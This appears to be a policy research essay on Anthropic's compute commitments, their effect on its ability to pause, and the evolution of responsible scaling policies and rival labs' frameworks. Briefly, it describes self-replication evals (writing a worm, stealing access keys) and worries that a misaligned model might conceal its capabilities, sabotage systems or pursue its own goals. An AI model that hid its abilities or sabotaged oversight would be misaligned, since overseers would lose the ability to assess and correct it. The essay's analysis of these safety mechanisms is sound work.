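Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its decisions in the first half of 2025 largely determined its capacity in the third quarter of 2026. The clearest cost of having too little was the higher price of short-term compute. Anthropic doesn't disclose the gap between its short-term and long-term prices. If long-term contracts were 11 percent cheaper, buying the same capacity through them would have let the company break even that quarter. If they were a third cheaper, it would have saved about $1.7 billion.

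Being able to buy compute late also gives a lab more reason to be cautious in advance. The newsvendor rule assumes that a seller who runs out loses the sale, but a lab that can still rent chips at the last minute loses only the difference in price. If early compute costs *c* and late compute costs *e*, the lab should reserve capacity until the chance of needing the last unit falls to *c/e*. When late compute costs 50 percent more, that chance is two thirds, so the lab should reserve only enough to cover the 33rd percentile of demand. When late compute costs twice as much, it should cover the median.

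This assumes that labs can still find compute when they buy late. The caps on Claude Code suggest that Anthropic couldn't find enough in the spring, and it lost the whole margin on customers it couldn't serve. The third-quarter figures give some idea of the loss. Anthropic spent $4.3 billion more on compute than in the second quarter and earned $5.4 billion more, so each extra dollar of compute brought in about $1.25, even at the inflated prices. The estimate is crude because some of the extra compute went to research and customers might have spent more anyway.

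A lack of chips may not explain all of the slower growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the weak quarter largely on the models. He says people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right, more compute would have helped growth less than one would expect from the shortage.

Anthropic also kept its position with business customers. Observer cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what companies spend on building language models into their own software, compared with 31 percent for OpenAI. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so the estimate deserves some caution.

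The sales forecast was probably too low. Tenfold growth from $9 billion would have brought Anthropic's sales to $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They will reach about $100 billion if they grow another 47 percent in the fourth quarter. Sales have therefore stayed close to the company's past trend and far above the $20 billion forecast that Reuters had reported. Ordering enough compute for the full trend would have been dangerous for a company with $9 billion of sales. But a moderately larger order in 2025 would have paid for itself, so Anthropic's caution cost it money, though not enough to threaten the business.

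### What the other companies did

The other labs bought more compute but also ran short. OpenAI had signed deals for more than 20 gigawatts by the autumn of 2025, yet in early 2026 it cut back Sora, its video generator, to free compute for its main services. Most of the capacity ordered in 2025 had not yet been built. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's plans with its contracts, but they cannot do the same for OpenAI, which has filed its prospectus only confidentially.

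In 2026, at least, a lab with spare compute had no trouble finding customers for it. SpaceX's AI division had expanded from about 200,000 chips to 555,000 and was aiming for a million, and it rented capacity to other labs when they ran short. Google pays it $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, in addition to what Anthropic pays, according to AI Central's *Sold Out*.

Google was renting those chips because it was short of capacity too. In March it told Meta that it couldn't supply as much Gemini use as Meta wanted to buy, and Meta asked its employees to economise. Both companies were spending heavily at the time. AI Central puts Alphabet's planned 2026 capital spending at $180–190 billion, a figure Alphabet has since raised, and Meta's at $115–135 billion.

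Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of the year because it rents nearly everything. By the end of June, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

None of this is evidence that a leading lab slowed its compute growth to save money. Anthropic came closest, but its spending on compute still more than quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. It had been cautious about how fast to grow, but became much less so when customers arrived. Factory capacity now limits the industry more than budgets do. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, had sold out a crucial stage of production through the end of 2026. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027.

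### How fixed contracts make it harder to slow down later

Under a take-or-pay contract, a lab pays for compute whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's deal with Amazon, described in Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, requires it to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036. If it used only $80 billion of services, it would owe Amazon the other $30 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion on such terms, although it pays only as they deliver the capacity.

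The largest contracts differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them, as Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times report.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only if Broadcom defaults |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Until July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
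| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Until April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Until May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |

A lab with take-or-pay contracts doesn't save the cost of the chips when it postpones a training run for safety reasons, because it pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months come to about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay left a quarter of that capacity idle, the company would pay roughly $2 billion for unused compute.

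During a compute shortage, a short delay in training might cost Anthropic little, because it could use the training chips to serve waiting customers or replace expensive short-term compute. A long delay is riskier because customers may move to better models from other labs, leaving Anthropic with fewer uses for the capacity but the same bills. Holding back a finished model costs money sooner, because the lab gives up the model's sales.

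Some of Anthropic's financing also becomes more expensive if revenue is slow. Under a deal from March 2026, it can cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which Broadcom may convert into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, that would cost about $1.7 billion more a year. Amazon offers up to $15 billion of financing in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. A delay for safety that reduced revenue or postponed new capacity could therefore make borrowing harder when Anthropic needed it, though neither arrangement forbids such a delay.

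The SpaceX contract leaves the most room to slow down. Anthropic could give notice in early 2027, leave between April and June, and stop paying about $37 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop this contract first anyway, because it is expensive and the company plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. The switch would improve Anthropic's margins but replace its most flexible large contract with ones it cannot leave.

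A lab that commits to less compute out of financial caution can therefore slow down later at lower cost, even if safety played no part in the decision. Under its commitments at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have paid for far less unused capacity during a long delay.

After the share sale, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and said that a stronger financial position only strengthened Anthropic's resolve. Mowshowitz, however, reads the October prospectus as ruling out pacing by Anthropic alone. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them, but Anthropic's contracts with suppliers still oblige it to pay for compute. If sales covered only Anthropic's other costs, its $237 billion would pay the committed compute bills until about early 2029.

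## How was a responsible scaling policy meant to slow a lab down?

A lab that has signed long contracts for chips can still choose not to train a new model on them. A lab with a responsible scaling policy tries to decide in advance when it will hold back. The nonprofit METR developed the idea under its earlier name, ARC Evals, and describes it in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

METR's main example is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. If the lab can't stop users from getting such help, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't stop thieves from taking the model's weights, it must protect them as well as possible and stop training models with that ability until its security is good enough.

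METR hoped that people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could both accept a rule under which labs stop if dangerous capabilities appear and otherwise carry on. The rule depends on accurate tests, and METR acknowledged that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new. METR also thought that some capabilities, such as automating AI research, might call for an indefinite pause, because the necessary safeguards could require major scientific advances.

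### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. The company promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

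Version 1 of the policy, which Anthropic (2023) wrote with METR's advice, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program is ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

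The test for self-copying shows how a threshold worked. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a worm that spreads across poorly protected computers, and another was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic set this bar low on purpose. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each try would pass about 65 percent of the tasks.

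Each level has two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, which are mostly about security, must be in place before the lab trains a model of that level. At ASL-3, non-state attackers, such as criminals, should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be able to steal them only at significant expense. Deployment measures must be in place before anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company. They include automatic detection of misuse and many hours of testing in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. A lab with good security but weak protection against misuse could therefore keep training a model but could not release it.

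### How often to test

A model can become dangerous in the middle of a training run, and a thief could steal it before the run ends. Under version 1 of its policy, Anthropic therefore had to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. Effective compute is roughly the amount of compute a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. If a lab uses twice as many operations as before and new methods make each operation twice as effective, effective compute has grown fourfold.

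Anthropic also wanted its tests to trigger an alarm with a sixfold margin of effective compute before the real danger. Suppose the alarm level is *W* and the danger begins at 6*W*. In the worst case, the lab tests a model just below *W*, gets no alarm, and tests again just below 4*W*. The model's effective compute would still have to grow by half to reach 6*W*, so the lab could continue training while it ran the tests.

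This calculation works only if the lab knows how much more compute it takes to get from a model that triggers the alarm to one that is dangerous. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure a year later because testing methods were not mature enough to support a precise margin.

### A model that reaches the threshold early

Suppose a lab's last tested model used 1 unit of effective compute, and the lab starts a four-month training run that will reach 16 units. It expects to need ASL-3 security only for a later model, so its security team is due to finish that work in six months.

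At a steady pace, the run reaches 4 units after one month. The lab tests the partly trained model, which passes three of the five tasks and sets off the alarm. The alarm level must lie between 1 and 4 units, because the previous model did not trigger it. With a sixfold margin, the danger begins between 6 and 24 units. If the lab had waited to test until the run finished at 16 units, it could have passed the start of the danger without knowing.

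Under version 1, the lab stops training and checks whether the alarm was too sensitive. If it was, the lab designs better tests, updates its published policy with the board's approval, and resumes training. If the danger is real, training cannot resume until the containment measures for the next level are in place. The security team finishes these at the end of month six, the rest of the run takes three more months, and the model is complete after nine months instead of four. The lab must then meet the deployment standard before anyone uses the model.

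A harsher procedure applies if a model has already crossed the danger threshold during training. The lab immediately locks down the weights, and its leaders decide whether to delete them.

In the example, the lab loses five months because its security was late. If the team had finished within the first month, the same alarm would have caused almost no delay. The threat of a pause therefore also gave labs a reason to build safeguards early, and a lab that always prepared in time would never have to stop.

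### Why the policy set no limit on buying compute

Neither version 1 nor version 2 limited how much compute Anthropic could buy. In version 1, Anthropic defined scaling as making AI systems broadly more capable, whether through more training compute or better algorithms. Ordering a data centre did not count as scaling under this definition, but Anthropic could train more capable models, even on old chips, only if its safeguards were ready.

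Tying a pause to test results suits a company that expects transformative AI soon but doesn't know exactly when. The company has to order compute a year or more ahead, based on a forecast, but it tests models that already exist. If a dangerous capability arrives two years earlier or later than expected, the same test should still detect it. A lab could consistently expect a "country of geniuses" in two years, order compute for it, and promise to stop if AI reached that level before the safeguards were ready.

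A lab would also need enough money to pause. In version 1 of its policy, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause in training or a long delay before release. During a pause, customers would keep using older models that had already passed their safety tests. The promise gave Anthropic a safety reason to be cautious with money, and its 2026 take-or-pay contracts make such a promise harder to keep.

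In version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic makes no equivalent promise about money. It instead commits to developing procedures for a pause, running exercises, and preparing internal stakeholders for the possibility.

### The dispute of 2023

The policies divided people who already agreed that AI could be catastrophic. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that *good* responsible scaling policies were concrete and basically necessary as a first step, while campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy to offer. He thought public support could decide whether good policies survived.

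Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea and is married to Anthropic's president, would have chosen an immediate worldwide pause if it had been up to him. But he expected far more people to accept a pause under stated conditions than an immediate one, and he hoped this broader agreement would lead to regulation.

Simeon Campos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, objected that the policies skipped a basic step of risk management, in which a company states how likely and how severe a harm it will accept and then derives its thresholds from that. Anthropic's test for self-copying was open to this criticism. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the test's boundary difficult to quantify in terms of risk to society. IAPS preferred limits such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. Such a limit would be easier to judge,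 though no lab in 2023 could have confidently measured its models against it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the policies fell far short of what the danger required. He wanted the world to stop building more powerful models, not continue until a test showed danger. A conditional pause would come too late if a model could hide its abilities, or if the first dangerous model appeared between two tests. Anthropic acknowledged the first problem in version 1 of its policy, warning that a misaligned ASL-4 model might conceal what it could do.

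Paul Christiano, who had contributed many of the ideas behind METR's proposal, took a position between the two camps. He believed that good policies would reduce the risk and make effective regulation more likely, but that voluntary promises were not enough. He would have favoured a long, enforced global pause if the world were united around avoiding catastrophe, including a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the moratorium would have limited the supply of compute.

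METR revised its proposal on 26 October after readers worried that people would treat the policies as a substitute for regulation. In the revised text, METR says it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and describes the policies as a first step that concerned labs could take on their own.

Part of this hope came true when eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But nobody outside Anthropic could enforce its promise to pause. The company ran the tests, judged the results and could change the rules with its own board's approval, so a pause depended on its leaders' willingness to keep the promise.

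### What changed in 2024

Version 2 took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic kept the fourfold test interval but relaxed much of what surrounded it.

| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that calls for full testing | Fourfold effective compute | Fourfold effective compute |
| Time limit | Three months | Six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| Safety margin | Sixfold effective compute | No fixed figure |
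| Standard of proof | The model stays below the alarm level on set tests | Anthropic makes a convincing case that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| If security is late | Pause training | Pause training of any equally or more capable model |
| If the lab already holds a dangerous model | Lock down the weights and consider deleting them | Use interim protection, or delete the weights if that isn't good enough |

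Anthropic said the three-month limit had made its teams put frequent testing ahead of good testing. Even with the longer six-month limit, growth in compute would normally require a new test sooner. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace it quadruples in less than five months.

By the same estimate, effective compute grows 35-fold a year, or almost sixfold in six months. A lab that saw an alarm and carried on at that average pace would have used up the old margin and reached the danger line in about half a year, and much sooner if it was in the middle of a large training run.

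The new standard of proof was stricter in that Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. But the decision now rested on the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, rather than on a score set in advance.

Anthropic also changed the thresholds. A model that could do the two-to-eight-hour tasks no longer required ASL-3 safeguards, only further investigation. A new threshold covered AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by making effective compute grow about 1,000-fold in a year, which would take two years at the average pace. Such a model needed at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic also expected to require stronger security and a strong case about the risk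 that the model was pursuing its own goals.

This threshold was the closest to transformative AI, but the policy was least complete there because Anthropic postponed defining the exact safeguards until its models came nearer to it.

### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer make a good enough case that the model couldn't substantially help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Under version 2 of the policy, that was enough to require the stronger safeguards, even though Anthropic had not established that the model could give such help.

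The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. To help protect the model's weights from theft, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are very large files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

Anthropic had changed the security requirement eight days earlier. The 2024 text required the company to be highly protected against theft by most attackers, including its own employees, with an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May and widened the exception to include employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic considered the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who reviewed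 Epoch's economic model, replied that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

His objection has force because Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security requirement. Under version 2, whether the company could continue training comparable models depended only on that requirement, while the protections against misuse affected only deployment. If Anthropic had failed the older security requirement, it would have had to pause training any model as capable as Opus 4. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have failed, since they don't know how many employees had the access in question or how well the company guarded against them.

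The episode also exposed a weakness in METR's proposal, which had assumed that a lab could tell the world when a model became dangerous. Anthropic instead spent at least nine months unable to show that the risk was either low or high. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, wrote in February 2026 that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a large randomised trial. This uncertainty was reason enough to add classifiers, but it would have been a weak basis for persuading rivals or governments to stop.

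### Did the policy ever halt a training run?

Anthropic's promise to pause apparently never stopped a training run. The promise stood from September 2023 until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed it, and the company announced no such halt. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one developer pausing to put safeguards in place while others move forward, and adds that this "has not yet arisen". This evidence is indirect, and Anthropic could have paused briefly without reporting it.

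The policy could have had an effect without ever causing a halt, since a lab that prepared its safeguards in time would never need to stop. Anthropic regards the pressure to prepare as one of the policy's successes, and the ASL-3 protections are the best evidence for that. Protecting a model against misuse required work from many departments with other priorities, and a published deadline tied to the next dangerous model gave them a common reason to do it. But the late change to the security requirement is evidence for another explanation of why no halt occurred, that Anthropic would adjust a safeguard before it would let one delay a model.

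The promise was more likely to be seriously tested at the next level, where Anthropic would have had to protect its weights against states, which is far harder than stopping criminals. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's claim that the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND is currently impossible. Preparation alone might not have been enough at that level, and keeping the promise could have meant a long pause.

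The prospect of such a pause gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed the threshold, and the company cited this incentive when it dropped the rule. The promise was therefore most likely to work when safeguards were affordable and a pause would be short, because the people deciding whether a model was dangerous had more to lose by saying yes if the pause would be long. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

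## What do the policies say when rivals do not slow down?

When Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, it argued that a careful company should not stop while less careful ones carried on. The people who designed responsible scaling policies had anticipated this problem and allowed for it.

METR's 2023 proposal suggested that labs write an exception into their policies. Under it, a lab might continue scaling if it thought other companies' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The lab would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

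The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund give the policy's example, in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Under version 2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer, not just a bad actor, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

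Readers could easily miss this exception because it was in a footnote. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. But Anthropic could use the exception only if it could point to a rival that was behaving worse.

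### What Anthropic promises on its own

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's earlier policy started with strong safeguards for future models and let the company lower them if competitors didn't match them. Version 3 starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier lab should do. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this division but changes some definitions. The table uses version 3.4.

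| What a model can do | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise governments on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which probably requires security against states |
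| Sabotage important systems that rely on it | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that AI won't commit sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe |
| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and test its models' alignment | Make a strong argument that states, the lab's own staff and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

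Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. The gap between what it recommends and what it commits to is widest for automated research, the capability closest to transformative AI. Anthropic thinks a lab with that capability probably needs security that can stop state-backed thieves, but it doesn't promise to have such security by then.

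Version 3 also removed the warning line for AI that can do an entry-level researcher's work. Crossing that line would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of such a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the line, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3 followed two weeks later and kept only the much higher threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so some of the analysis remained available, but crossing the old line no longer obliged the company to provide it.

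Anthropic replaced the pause with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one goal, which was for the company to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside testers it rewards for doing so. Anthropic set the goal in February with a deadline of 1 January 2027. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of outside testers between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

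That was a demanding test with a measurable result. Other goals are easier to complete. One only required Anthropic to launch several ambitious security projects. After launching them, Anthropic replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the risks of its public models and of any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and explains whether the benefits justify those risks. If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk from AI is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

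When that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. This makes the decision harder to make quietly, but every lab in a close race could still claim that its own models add little to the danger.

### When must Anthropic still delay?

Anthropic keeps two conditional promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors.

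If Anthropic has built a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, this duty ends and it can continue even without such an argument.

If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must also delay until it matches or exceeds their overall safety. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up but doesn't have to delay.

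Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic may then continue if it publishes its reasoning and gets the necessary approval. Anthropic has therefore not promised unilateral restraint in the situation where restraint would put a lab at the greatest disadvantage.

The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

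Dramatic acceleration means progress at least twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and at least twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly. In the policy's example, effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, with three times as much compute and methods three times as efficient. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow about 81-fold. Anthropic must also think the trend is likely to produce even greater acceleration.

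In July, Anthropic clarified that this part of the threshold does not cover AI that merely keeps progress steady. If human researchers were running out of ideas and AI made up for it, so that models improved as fast as before, the lab would not have crossed it, even if it could not work without its AI. Anthropic reasoned that progress might well continue at the same pace instead of speeding up.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is close to the policy's definition but doesn't meet it, because the policy counts progress in AI capabilities as a whole and because AI was already helping with the research a year earlier.

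Versions 3.0 and 3.4 make the same promises about competitors, and neither defines "soon" or "significant lead" numerically. In April, Anthropic added that it could also pause in other circumstances, and version 3.4 says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic says it could always have done this and that the new wording only made that clearer. The wording allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it to.

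The company soon used that permission. In November, it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei calls the measures voluntary and unilateral, and says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

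Permission to slow down is less useful to other labs than a rule, because they can't predict when Anthropic will slow down or for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns earlier in the year were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic may move in that direction. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI research should proceed.

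### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what all the frontier labs do. If one stopped to build safeguards and the others did not, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. The lab that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME when the new policy came out that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued.

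Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the tests gave ambiguous results, and American politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. The next level of safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined that level loosely enough to meet it easily, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, had argued for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He thought the only plausible ways to protect the weights against states by then were to pause, perhaps for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that it amounted to a pause. The staff preparing for that level of security could try long shots that would probably fail, or make small improvements and hope the deadline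 was far away. Neither option gave them the urgency that the ASL-3 deadline had.

He also doubted that a pause would alert the world, because it would probably look like a false alarm while the evidence remained ambiguous. He allowed that pausing alone might one day be the best way to warn people, but he didn't want the company to commit to it in advance. A company that makes a rigid promise may have to take the wrong action when circumstances change, and its staff may be tempted to satisfy the promise's wording instead of its purpose.

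Karnofsky thought the old policy was badly designed, and he would have pushed for a much less ambitious one if he had known how hard it would be for people to accept changes. He did not claim that the danger from current models had suddenly become high, or that Anthropic had only just noticed the lack of regulation.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. Mowshowitz recalls in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when a critic complained in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Hubinger answered that they were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read the policy.

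Habryka and Mowshowitz do not think Anthropic should have kept the rule just because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. They object that Anthropic benefited from the promise, because people who believed it took jobs there or criticised the company less, and they think Anthropic should face consequences for breaking it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for being open about the change, but he now treats its commitments as statements of intent and expects the reversal to make labs and governments less willing to trust such promises.

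Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for it. He also asks for specifics about who promised what and who made important plans on that basis, and is surprised by how few he has seen. Hubinger says he claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

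The old exception is a weaker defence than it first appears. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a careless rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. Under version 3, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic may cross one first, and the added risk need not be small. Anthropic had warned readers that competitors might change its behaviour, but not that it might cross a threshold first without the safeguards it considered necessary.

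Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, concedes that the company misjudged how the political environment would develop, but thinks the new commitments still have force because outsiders can verify more of what Anthropic discloses. Mowshowitz says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period despite significant harm to its own interests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, written after the November announcements, he still doubted Amodei's promise to stop if AI could not be built safely, and he saw no explanation of how Amodei would find that out.

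Williams and Freund, giving their own views on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, first reacted badly to version 3 but later saw it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could have kept the promise and paused, with the loss of influence it feared. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to describe the extra risk as small even when it was not. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they prefer.

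They still think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. If Anthropic instead admits to high risk in a report and justifies deploying anyway, it will not provoke the same reaction. Other labs may also use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing anything comparable. Anthropic also largely reviews its own work, since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

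Anthropic has addressed some of this. In April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund had also argued that a company that blames competition for its choices should push harder for regulation, and by November Amodei was proposing legislation to limit the speed of AI development at every frontier lab. Williams and Freund also suggested guaranteeing a minimum of staff or money for the roadmap's goals, but version 3.4 contains no such guarantee.

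### What other labs have promised

Other frontier labs have also taken careless rivals into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* each link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the year of each version, and later rules may differ.

| Lab and version | Does it cover training or only release? | Can it require a halt? | What may a rival's conduct change? |
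|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Both | Yes, if Anthropic has a significant lead or all relevant rivals are careful | A rival that catches up can end the duty to delay, while careful rivals can create one |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Mainly release at the "High" level, and development too at "Critical" | Yes, at "Critical", until it has defined adequate safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones |
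| Google DeepMind (2025) | Mainly release, plus some internal use and security for the weights | It can block a release | DeepMind may make its own measures depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones |
| Meta (February 2025) | Both | Yes, at "critical" risk | A similar rival model can lower the risk Meta assigns to its own |

OpenAI's exception has more conditions than Anthropic's old one. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has developed or released a model with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own requirements only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If several labs followed this rule, each could still relax its safeguards a little after another did, but none could become less protective than the least careful lab.

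Meta's policy has a similar effect because it counts a risk as critical only if Meta's model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Once another company releases a model that can do the same, the risk from Meta's model no longer counts as critical, even if the model is just as dangerous.

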